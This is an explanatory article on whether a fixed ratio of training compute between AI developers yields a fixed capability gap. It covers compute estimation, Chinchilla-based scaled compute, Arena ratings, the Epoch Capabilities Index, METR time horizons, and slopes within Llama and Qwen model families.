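# Capability gaps between AI models compared with differences in their training compute

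## What is being compared: training compute, capability scores and gaps

Developers of large language models use very different amounts of computation to train them. Llama 3.1 405B took about fifty times as many arithmetic operations to train as Meta's smaller Llama 3-8B. The larger model is also more capable. In tests by the research institute Epoch AI, it correctly answered 51% of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the smaller one answered 30%. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out how much additional computation improves capability in general, and whether the same multiple of computation produces the same improvement in each new generation of models.

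Much of the interest in this comparison comes from policy and from competition between developers. Export limits on AI chips, or a lack of money, can leave a country or company with a fraction of its rivals' computation. If a developer can never use more than a tenth of the leader's computation, it may stay equally far behind as both train larger models. It may instead catch up if each further increase in computation improves capability less than the one before, or fall further behind if each increase improves it more. Anyone who argues that a limit on computation will hold a developer a fixed distance behind is assuming the first outcome. Researchers can test this assumption on existing models, but they need an estimate of the computation used to train each model and a score for its capability.

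### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, used to train a model. Many developers do not publish it, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database, describes two main ways to do this.

Where the size of the model and the amount of training text are known, one can count the operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model). Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

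training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for any one token, only the active parameters count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would have put its estimated compute above that of Llama 3.1 405B.

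The other method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI prefers counting where it can, since utilisation is often a guess. It used both methods for two Meta models. Llama 2-70B took 1.72 million chip-hours at a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, which at 40% utilisation gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, against 8.4 × 10^23 by counting. For Llama 3-70B, the hardware method gave 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, over 50% more than the 6.3 × 10^24 from counting, even though Meta had disclosed a good deal about the model. Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the two.

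GPT-4's training compute is much harder to estimate, because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data. Epoch AI used secondhand reports of the hardware and training time to estimate it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. The compute ratio between Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 (the first model's training compute divided by the second's) is 1.8 using the central estimates. It ranges from 0.9 to 4.6 across the interval for GPT-4, so it is uncertain which model used more compute.

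Other entries rest on less evidence. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI started from a reported budget of about 20 million euros and a rental price of 1.9 euros per chip-hour. For a 2024 version of GLM-4, a Chinese model, it multiplied a published token count by an unsourced parameter count that it had found elsewhere. Epoch AI grades its figures by confidence, and the 90% band is a factor of 3 either way for entries marked confident, 10 for likely and 31 for speculative. Errors of that size can considerably change a fitted slope. For some models, Epoch AI has also inferred compute from benchmark scores. It warns against using those figures to study how scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

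### Overtrained models and scaled compute

Two developers can spend the same training compute in quite different ways, one on a large network that sees little text and the other on a small network that sees a great deal. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), looked for the best split. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text:

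loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the lowest loss any model can reach, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The term with N is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The best use of a given compute budget is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so N and D should increase together as the budget grows. This rule is named after Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained according to it, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

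Developers often ignore the rule on purpose. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may do better with a small model trained for far longer. Meta did this with the smaller Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The Chinese company Alibaba went further with Qwen3-8B, training it on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 for each of its 8 billion parameters. This took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate in *UberWeb*, about twice as much as Llama 2-70B.

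Most of that extra computation went into shrinking a data penalty that was already small. Scaled compute corrects for this. It is the least compute that would reach the same training loss if the developer had balanced model size and data optimally. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, use it throughout, following earlier work by David Owen, and they count only pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from a mass of text. One puts the model's actual N and D into the loss formula to get its predicted loss, looks for the pair with the smallest product that gives the same loss, and multiplies that product by six. The minimum lies where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. If l is the predicted loss minus E, this gives

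N_opt = (A(α+β)/(lβ))^(1/α) and D_opt = (B(α+β)/(lα))^(1/β)

A simplified version shows the size of the effect. It sets both exponents to one third, which is close to published estimates, and the optimum to exactly 20 tokens per parameter. The two penalties are then equal at the best split. Qwen3-8B was trained on 225 times the optimal number of tokens for its size, so its data penalty is only about a sixth of its size penalty. A balanced model with the same predicted loss would have about 41 billion parameters and 0.8 trillion training tokens. Training it would take about 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, which is Qwen3-8B's scaled compute and a ninth of the compute Alibaba used. Llama 2-70B was close to balance, so its scaled compute is only about 1% below its raw compute. Qwen3-8B therefore has twice the raw compute of Llama 2-70B but a quarter of its scaled compute.

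The correction matters just as much for a slope. The raw compute ratio between Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3-8B is about 53, and the scaled ratio, using the same simplified formula, is about 245. A score difference between the two models is therefore spread over 1.7 tenfold increases in training compute with the raw ratio and 2.4 with the scaled ratio, so the capability gained per tenfold increase is nearly 30% lower with the scaled ratio.

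Scaled compute also has weaknesses. The loss formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues to replicate the fit. Qwen3-8B was trained on 72 times as much text as that. Hoffmann and colleagues' methods also disagree with one another. For a model with 67 billion parameters, the recommended number of training tokens is 1.7 trillion by one method and 4.1 trillion by another. The 20-to-1 rule has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original analysis can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, but that the choice hardly changes the recommended ratio. Scaled compute seems the better measure when a comparison mixes overtrained models with balanced ones, though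 for heavily overtrained models it is an extrapolation.

### Scores for capability

The simplest score is accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. It runs from 0 to 100%, and near either end it stops distinguishing between models. Two models that both score 98% may differ a great deal on harder questions. Three other scales avoid this ceiling.

Arena ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website on which users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rating works like the Elo rating of chess players. If model A's rating exceeds model B's by d points, then

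probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Chatbot Arena's ratings, a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, 200 points to 76% and 400 points to 91%. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update, published when the site had collected over 130,000 votes, LMSYS at first adjusted ratings after each vote, as chess federations do after each game. It then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each AI model's strength as fixed and finds the ratings that make the whole record of votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. At the time of the update, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 1217 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 1112, a gap at which users would prefer GPT-4-Turbo about 65% of the time.

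Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only within one pool of models and voters. The same update contains a warning about small gaps. Two versions of GPT-4, dated March and June 2023, were 49 points apart, and LMSYS could not tell whether users really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opponents had changed. Nothing suggests the two versions differed much in training compute.

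The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who give each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Ho and colleagues estimated all the parameters jointly from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks have models in common, the fit can place two models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so plotting its results against compute afterwards is not circular.

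The fit leaves the zero point and the unit open, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 7% and GPT-5 at 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and at 1% and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. The same 20-point ECI gap therefore corresponds to 80 percentage points on one test and 24 on the other. A model can also have more than one ECI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 138.1 when it answers directly and 142.5 when it may first reason at length, with identical training compute. All values can shift a little whenever Epoch AI adds new results and refits.

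Time horizons come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The lengths range from a few seconds (pick out the file that is a shell script) through 56 minutes (write a program that converts data to another format) to 8 hours and more. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted, for each model,

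probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time that successful people took, β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h the probability is exactly 50%, so h is the length of task on which the model succeeds half the time. For a stricter success rate the same curve gives a shorter horizon: Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%, which implies a β close to 1 with natural logarithms. Horizons of single models have wide error bars. The errors largely go in the same direction for all models, though, because a task sample that happens to be easy lengthens every horizon at once, and Kwa and colleagues trust the trend more than any single value. Comparisons between models benefit from this too.

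The index and the horizon are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with their capability number (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that the horizon doubles with about every 5 ECI points. At that rate, a lead of 10 ECI points would mean a horizon four times as long.

### When a fixed ratio gives a fixed gap

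The hypothesis that a fixed compute ratio gives a fixed gap has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute C:

capability = a + k × log10(C)

Here k is the slope, the capability gained per tenfold step, and a stands for everything else, including the quality of the data and the methods. For two models that share the same a, subtraction removes it:

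gap = k × log10(C1/C2)

The predicted gap depends only on the ratio of the two models' training compute. A tenfold ratio gives a gap of k, whether the models were trained with 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP or 10^27 and 10^28. A threefold ratio gives 0.48k and a hundredfold ratio gives 2k. The central estimates for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 differ by a factor of 1.8, which would give a gap of about a quarter of k.

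If the slope k changes, the gap changes with it. The following table shows three cases with invented numbers. In each, a leader multiplies its compute by ten every generation and a follower always has a tenth of the leader's. The slope starts at 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, then stays the same, falls by 30% per generation or rises by 40% per generation.

| Generation | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Gap, stable k | Gap, falling k | Gap, rising k |
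|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 3 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10 | 4.9 | 19.6 |

With a falling slope, the gap in points halves by the third generation, even though the follower never gets a larger share of the compute. With a rising slope, the gap nearly doubles. In all three scenarios, if both developers move along the same curve, the follower in generation 2 has the compute that the leader had in generation 1, and so reaches the score that the leader had then. A follower can therefore stay one generation behind indefinitely while the gap in points shrinks or grows.

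For time horizons, the straight line applies to the logarithm of the horizon. The slope is then an elasticity, the percentage change in horizon for a one percent change in compute. With an elasticity of 0.6, a model trained with ten times the compute has a horizon about four times as long (10^0.6 ≈ 4). Two models with that compute ratio might have horizons of 15 minutes and 1 hour in one generation, and 4 hours and 16 hours in a later one. The ratio between horizons is four both times, but the difference grows from 45 minutes to 12 hours.

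Whether a gap counts as stable depends partly on the scale. Gaps in benchmark accuracy must eventually shrink as models improve, because no score can exceed 100%. Gaps in hours must widen if time horizons grow while the ratio between them stays constant. The formulas for the Arena rating and the ECI don't force gaps to shrink or widen, but both measures depend on someone's decision about what counts as an equal step in capability.

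### Slopes that answer different questions

People speak of "the" slope of capability against compute, and the studies measure at least three different ones.

One approach is to compare models of several sizes that a developer trained at about the same date with the same data and methods, so that differences in their scores show the effect of compute. This comes closest to a controlled experiment, and a developer can use it to estimate how much capability it would lose by running its own method on a tenth of the compute.

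One can also compare all models released at about the same date, whoever made them, but a then differs from model to model. If the developers with the most compute also have the best data and researchers, the line comes out too steep, because it attributes the effect of those advantages to compute. If skilled developers have little compute, the line comes out too flat. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3-70B, and within three weeks the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V2 took about an eighth of the training compute of Llama 3-70B, 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP against 7.9 × 10^24. It scored 42% on GPQA Diamond and Llama 3-70B scored 38%, a difference within the test's error margins. A same-date slope is a fair description of the market at that moment but a weaker estimate of the effect of compute.

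The slope along the frontier over time uses only the most capable models of each period. It reflects both growth in compute and algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given capability. For example, if k within a recipe is 10, and better methods cut the compute needed for any given score to a third while frontier compute grows tenfold, the methods add 10 × log10(3), or about 5 points, and the frontier slope is about 15. The two influences are hard to separate in the data. Pimpale and colleagues fitted straight lines to frontier models and predicted Arena ratings well from scaled compute, and also from release date alone, with an R² above 0.91 in both cases.

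The forecast for the developer held to a tenth of a rival's compute depends on which slope is used. If the developer knows the same methods as the rival, the slope within a recipe applies, and in the example the developer is 10 points behind. Using the frontier line would put the gap at 15 points, overstating the effect of the compute limit by half. If the developer also lacks the rival's methods, it may be 15 points behind or more, but additional chips would make up only 10 of them.

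## Models built with one recipe at several sizes

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. It trained all three on about the same 15 trillion tokens of text and gave them the same basic network design, so the gaps between their scores should come mostly from the 53-fold range in training compute.

Ho and colleagues fitted slopes of capability against compute within families of models built with one recipe at several sizes, and also across models from all developers and years. Comparing the two gives an idea of how much differences in data and methods distort the slope across all models.

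Their k is the gain per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase in compute gives a gain of ln(10) × k, or about 2.3k. Across all the models with compute estimates, k was 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.24. Within model families, it averaged 0.168. They had expected the first figure to be too high because a line fitted to all models also includes the effect of algorithmic progress. On these numbers, roughly a quarter of the 0.22 comes from something other than compute.

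A developer can run a cleaner experiment than this on its own models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that before training the 405B model, Meta trained many small models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, and found the best size for each budget. It fitted a line relating compute to the probability that these models assigned to the right answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and then a curve relating that probability to accuracy. Meta extrapolated over nearly four orders of magnitude of compute, and the forecast slightly underestimated the 405B model's score. If the slope of the line had fallen over that range, the forecast should have been too high. This is weak evidence, though, because the 70B model already scored 94.8% and the 405B model 96.9%, and so close to the ceiling even a large error in estimating capability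 would barely change the predicted score.

### Slopes in three Llama families

Ho and colleagues had enough data for three model families that they considered free of distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. All three are from Meta, and they are LLaMA and LLaMA 2, both from 2023, and LLaMA 3.1. They included a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, only in a variant of the analysis that admits distilled models. The last two columns below show the gain per tenfold step, calculated from their estimates of k.

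| Models fitted | k | Capability units per tenfold step | ECI points per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | about 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | about 11 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | about 6 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.39 | about 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (classed as distilled) | 0.15 | 0.35 | about 8 |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.51 | about 12 |

Models scored on both scales give a factor for converting Ho and colleagues' units to ECI points. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 units and 130 ECI points, and GPT-5 has 2.65 units and 150 points, which gives about 24 points per unit. Comparing GPT-5 with OpenAI's o3, which has 2.51 units and 146.8 points in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, gives 23. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 gives only 18, but o3 and Grok 4 are so close to GPT-5 that small errors change the ratio a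 lot. Replacing the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the October 2024 version gives 29. The index also now uses a Bayesian fit, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, while the paper used least squares. A factor of about 23 seems reasonable, but the last column could easily be off by a fifth.

At the average slope, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute and the same methods would be about 9 ECI points behind, nearly half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. With a third of the compute, it would be about 4 points behind. At the LLaMA 3.1 slope, the gaps would be about 6 and 3 points.

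Each of these slopes is estimated from very few models. Ho and colleagues count four in each family, but Meta offered Llama 3.1 in only three sizes, so the fourth is presumably another version of one of these. They attribute much of the uncertainty in their estimate of algorithmic progress to the slope, k. The estimated compute needed for a given capability falls 4-fold a year with LLaMA 2's slope and 20-fold with LLaMA 3.1's. They trust LLaMA 3.1's slope least. They could not explain why it was so low, but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it.

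### Time horizons in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for the same kind of slope in METR's time horizon. Their forecasts assume that the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute stays constant, and model families offered a way to check this. They chose Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and fitted

log(time horizon) = a constant for each family and benchmark + elasticity × log(training compute)

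to 30 data points spread over about four tenfold steps. The separate constants allow each group of points its own level, but all the groups must share one slope. The elasticity came out at about 0.45. A tenfold step therefore makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long (10^0.454), and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

Whitfill and colleagues measured how much of the variation within the groups a single slope could explain. This shared-slope R² would equal 1 only if every group had the same slope and every point lay on its group's line. With raw training compute it was 0.906. The points levelled off at the top, however, and the researchers suspected this was partly because Meta had increased the number of Llama's parameters from one size to the next without adding training text. When they recalculated with scaled compute, R² rose to 0.949, so scaled compute accounted for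 nearly half of the variation that raw compute had left unexplained.

The high R² values are less impressive than they sound because the points come from only two families, and the same model can appear several times, once for each benchmark. Llama 3.1 has three sizes, so most of the 30 points presumably come from Qwen 2.5.

The horizons are also rougher than METR's usual figures. For Llama, Whitfill and colleagues ran the models on METR's own tasks, but with less care than METR normally takes, and they advise giving these results less weight. For Qwen, they inferred horizons from benchmark scores using the method in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which requires an estimate of how long each question takes a person. If scores are available for individual tasks or for easy and hard subsets, the method estimates both the horizon and β, the steepness of the success curve.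 If only an overall score is available, it assumes β = 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average on METR's own tasks, and finds the horizon that would produce that score.

A simplified case shows why the assumption matters. If every question on a benchmark takes a person t minutes and a model answers a share s correctly, then

log2(horizon / t) = ln(s / (1 − s)) / β

With β = 0.6, raising the score from 50% to 73% makes the horizon about 3.2 times as long. If the true β is 1.2, the horizon grows only 1.8 times. A wrong β stretches or compresses every gap on that benchmark by the same factor, which can distort the elasticity a good deal while leaving the line straight. METR found this on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose true β is much higher than 0.6, where the method made progress between models look faster than it was. On METR's own tasks, where the true horizons are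 known, the inferred horizons were usually within 25% of them and always within a factor of two. METR warns that the errors can be large when a model's horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's tasks, which could easily be the case for the smallest Qwen models.

The rule of thumb of 5 ECI points per doubling of the horizon, which also appears in Epoch AI's *FAQ*, puts the two studies on one scale. A horizon 2.8 times as long is 1.5 doublings, or 7 to 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is between the 6 points for LLaMA 3.1 and the average of 9, and close to the 8 for Qwen 2.5. Ho and colleagues' fitted formula relating their capability number to the horizon gives similar results, with an elasticity of 0.44 for LLaMA 3.1 and 0.55 for Qwen 2.5. The agreement is encouraging, but the studies use two of the same families and overlapping kinds of benchmark scores, so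 they would share many errors. They also measure compute differently. Ho and colleagues used raw figures, while Whitfill and colleagues' 0.45 comes from the scaled fit.

### Does the slope fall at larger scale?

LLaMA 3.1 is the newest of the three Llama families and has the lowest slope. A tenfold difference in training compute would correspond to a gap of about 6 ECI points in LLaMA 3.1, down from about 11 in LLaMA 2, and the gap may keep shrinking in later families.

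Whitfill and colleagues also tested for a falling slope within the families. They replaced the straight line with a curve whose elasticity is β × C^ρ, where C is scaled compute, β is now a fitted constant, and ρ sets how the elasticity changes as compute grows. The elasticity is constant if ρ is zero and falls if ρ is negative. The best fit had a negative ρ, and R² rose again, to 0.972. Adding a parameter never makes a fit worse, so some of that rise is not evidence of a falling elasticity, and Whitfill and colleagues regard the result as weak evidence at most. If it held, their forecast delay for a one-week horizon would lengthen from two years to seven.

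Meta's benchmark results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* show the same flattening within Llama 3.1. The table below gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in compute between neighbouring sizes, using both raw compute and scaled compute from the simplified formula. That formula gives 1.5 × 10^23 for the 8B model, 4.0 × 10^24 for the 70B and 3.7 × 10^25 for the 405B.

| Benchmark | Scores at 8B, 70B, 405B (%) | Raw, 8B to 70B | Raw, 70B to 405B | Scaled, 8B to 70B | Scaled, 70B to 405B |
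|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 48.3, 66.4, 73.3 | 19 | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 51.9, 68.0, 73.8 | 17 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 32.8, 46.7, 51.1 | 15 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 72.6, 80.5, 89.0 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 9 |

On three of the four benchmarks, a tenfold increase in training compute raises the score about half as much between the two larger models as between the two smaller ones. Using scaled compute only partly closes this difference, and the ceiling at 100% explains some of the rest. The ECI formula uses a log-odds scale, which allows for the ceiling. On that scale, the gain per tenfold increase in scaled compute still falls by 35 to 40% on MMLU-Pro and MATH, but rises on HumanEval. With three sizes, each comparison is between only two slopes, so a poor result for the 405B model or a very good one for the 70B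 would be enough to produce the pattern.

The families also differ in training compute, with LLaMA 2 ranging from about 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^23 FLOP and LLaMA 3.1 from 7 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. These ranges hardly overlap, so comparing the families can't show whether the slope fell because Meta changed its methods or because returns to compute diminish for every developer above 10^24 FLOP.

Meta's decision to train every LLaMA 3.1 size on the same text does not by itself explain that family's low slope, because the LLaMA 2 sizes also shared one body of text and have the highest slope of the three. Switching to scaled compute with the simplified formula lowers LLaMA 2's k by about a fifth, to 0.16, and LLaMA 3.1's by nearly 30%, to 0.09, which widens the relative gap between the two families.

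The shared text could still explain some of the flattening at the top. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a loss formula in which, for any fixed amount of text, the best achievable loss gets worse once a model passes a critical size, however much compute the developer uses. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger model always lowers the loss a little. If the newer formula is right, the gains in any family that grows only in parameters must eventually flatten for lack of text. The 405B model was probably well below the critical size, since Meta's scaling experiments had put the best model for its compute budget at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, almost exactly what Meta built.

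### Help from the larger models

Distillation may explain more of the low slope. A small model that learns from a larger one's outputs gains capability that its own training compute doesn't account for. This raises the capability of the small models in the family but not the large ones, so the slope comes out too flat.

Ho and colleagues kept LLaMA 3.1 in their main analysis because, as far as they knew, Meta had not distilled the smaller models. Whitfill and colleagues likewise describe distillation in both of their families as minimal. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training. This phase follows pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions and sharpens particular skills. Meta found that the 8B and 70B models improved significantly when trained on data from a larger model, while the 405B model gained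 nothing from training on its own output. This may not strictly be distillation, but it affects the comparison in the same way.

A training recipe with plenty of targeted maths and code also seems to help small models most. Meta tried a final stage of pretraining on the training questions of two maths benchmarks, gradually lowering the learning rate to zero. This improved the 8B model's results by 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 6.4% on MATH, but hardly changed the 405B model's results. Meta left benchmark training sets out of this stage for the released models, so the experiment does not mean that their scores are inflated.

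Over a 53-fold range of compute, a k of 0.12 implies a difference of about 0.48 capability units between the 8B and 405B models, while the average slope of LLaMA and LLaMA 2 implies 0.75. By this rough calculation, help from the larger model would have had to raise the 8B model by nearly 0.3 units, or about 6 ECI points, to explain the whole shortfall. For comparison, Ho and colleagues' scores for the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 0.16 units. Such help could plausibly account for part of the low slope, but explaining all of it would take an unusually large boost.

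Qwen 2.5 complicates this explanation. Ho and colleagues class the family as distilled, but Whitfill and colleagues do not. If distillation flattens slopes, Qwen 2.5 should have a flatter slope than a family trained without distillation, but its k of 0.15 is higher than LLaMA 3.1's. Including Qwen 2.5 lowers the average k only from 0.168 to 0.1625. Either the distillation labels are unreliable, which is likely given how little developers disclose, or other differences between recipes affect the slope as much as distillation does.

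The flatter slope is probably too optimistic for a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute. The company that made the 8B model could use its own 405B model to help train it, and a developer with little compute usually has no such model of its own. The slopes of about 10 points from LLaMA and LLaMA 2 may be better estimates for such a developer, although those models are more than three years old and were trained with far less compute than current ones.

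Neither study includes a family from 2025 or 2026, so the fall from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1 is still only one step between two generations. Newer families would also make worse experiments. Ho and colleagues think that many recent models were trained partly on undisclosed amounts of synthetic data (text written by other models). They say even a frontier model such as o3 may be partly a distillation of GPT-4.5. Overtraining has also increased, as with Qwen3-8B, so the choice between raw and scaled compute would matter even more.

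## Benchmark accuracy plotted against training compute

Few model families are built with one recipe, so many comparisons pool models from all developers and plot their scores on a single test against their estimated training compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) does this for two tests. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Below that level, most models barely beat random guessing, and some do worse because they fail to follow the question format. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a competition mathematics benchmark, accuracy rises by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

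Epoch AI's table behind the plot covers models from June 2023 to October 2024. Only 20 of its 48 entries for GPQA Diamond and 12 of its 42 for MATH Level 5 have a compute estimate. The estimates range from 4.3 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about two orders of magnitude. The best-scoring models are among those without an estimate. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, while the highest-scoring model with an estimate, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 51%.

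The slope depends heavily on which models are included. A straight line through all 20 models on GPQA Diamond rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in training compute, but much of that rise comes from the six models below 10^24 FLOP, which score between 6% and 32%. A line through only the 14 models at or above 10^24 FLOP rises by about 4 points. Denain mentions models that the table lacks, such as DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so the published slope of 12 points probably comes from a larger set.

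### Compute and release date in one line

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. DeepSeek-V2 came out eleven months later and scored 42% with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth as much. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, DeepSeek-V2 should have scored about 16 points lower than GPT-4, but it scored 9 points higher. The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute has little effect on this comparison, because even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is eight times DeepSeek-V2's figure.

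A year of better methods more than offset the compute deficit. But at 12 points per tenfold change in compute, those methods would have had to cut the compute needed about 100-fold to explain the whole 25-point difference between predicted and actual accuracy. Ho and colleagues estimated a saving of only 4-fold to 20-fold a year. Some of the difference is therefore probably specific to these two models, or the 12-point slope is too steep.

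Like Ho and colleagues' slope across all models, this pooled fit mixes the effect of compute with that of release date. Here, though, GPT-4 makes the line flatter, because it is the oldest of the 14 models above 10^24 FLOP and one of the largest. Adding release date to the 14-model fit gives about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute and 13 points per year. The yearly figure depends largely on GPT-4, the only one of the 14 released before 2024.

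Models trained with about the same compute can score very differently on MATH Level 5. Llama 3-70B scored 22%. Three months later, Llama 3.1-70B scored 39% with the same estimated compute, a gain as large as the one Denain attributes to a tenfold increase in compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B used almost exactly as much compute as each Llama model and scored 58%.

### Why accuracy gaps grow and then shrink

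A fixed compute ratio would not give a fixed gap in accuracy, even with perfect compute estimates and identical methods, because scores follow an S-curve between a test's floor and its ceiling. David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) modeled scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, as an S-shaped function of training compute, according to Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025). Ruan's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reached a similar result with about 100 public models. It found that several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models followed smooth S-curves, and that model families differed only in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

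The table below shows how a tenfold increase in training compute changes accuracy when accuracy follows an S-curve. In this example, each tenfold increase adds 1 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

| Follower's score | Leader's score, with ten times the compute | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
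| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

The compute ratio and the underlying difference in capability are the same in every row, but the accuracy gap changes. It is small while the test is too hard for both models, widest when their scores are in the middle of the range, and nearly zero when the test is too easy for both. A developer that always has a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore seem to fall behind and then catch up on every test, even though its capability relative to the leader had not changed.

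GPQA Diamond scores have already covered much of this curve. Epoch AI records 35% for Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025. At 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a straight line from Llama 3.1 405B's 51% would pass 100% after about four more such increases, so the slope has to flatten before then.

In Epoch AI's table of MATH Level 5 scores, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was 23 points behind the best closed model in September 2024, with Qwen2.5-72B at 58% and o1-mini at 81%. In January 2025, according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1 was 2 points behind o3-mini. The ceiling on scores doesn't explain all of this change, because the models are not matched for compute and DeepSeek-R1 was a real advance. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling by combining many tests, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59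 of them.

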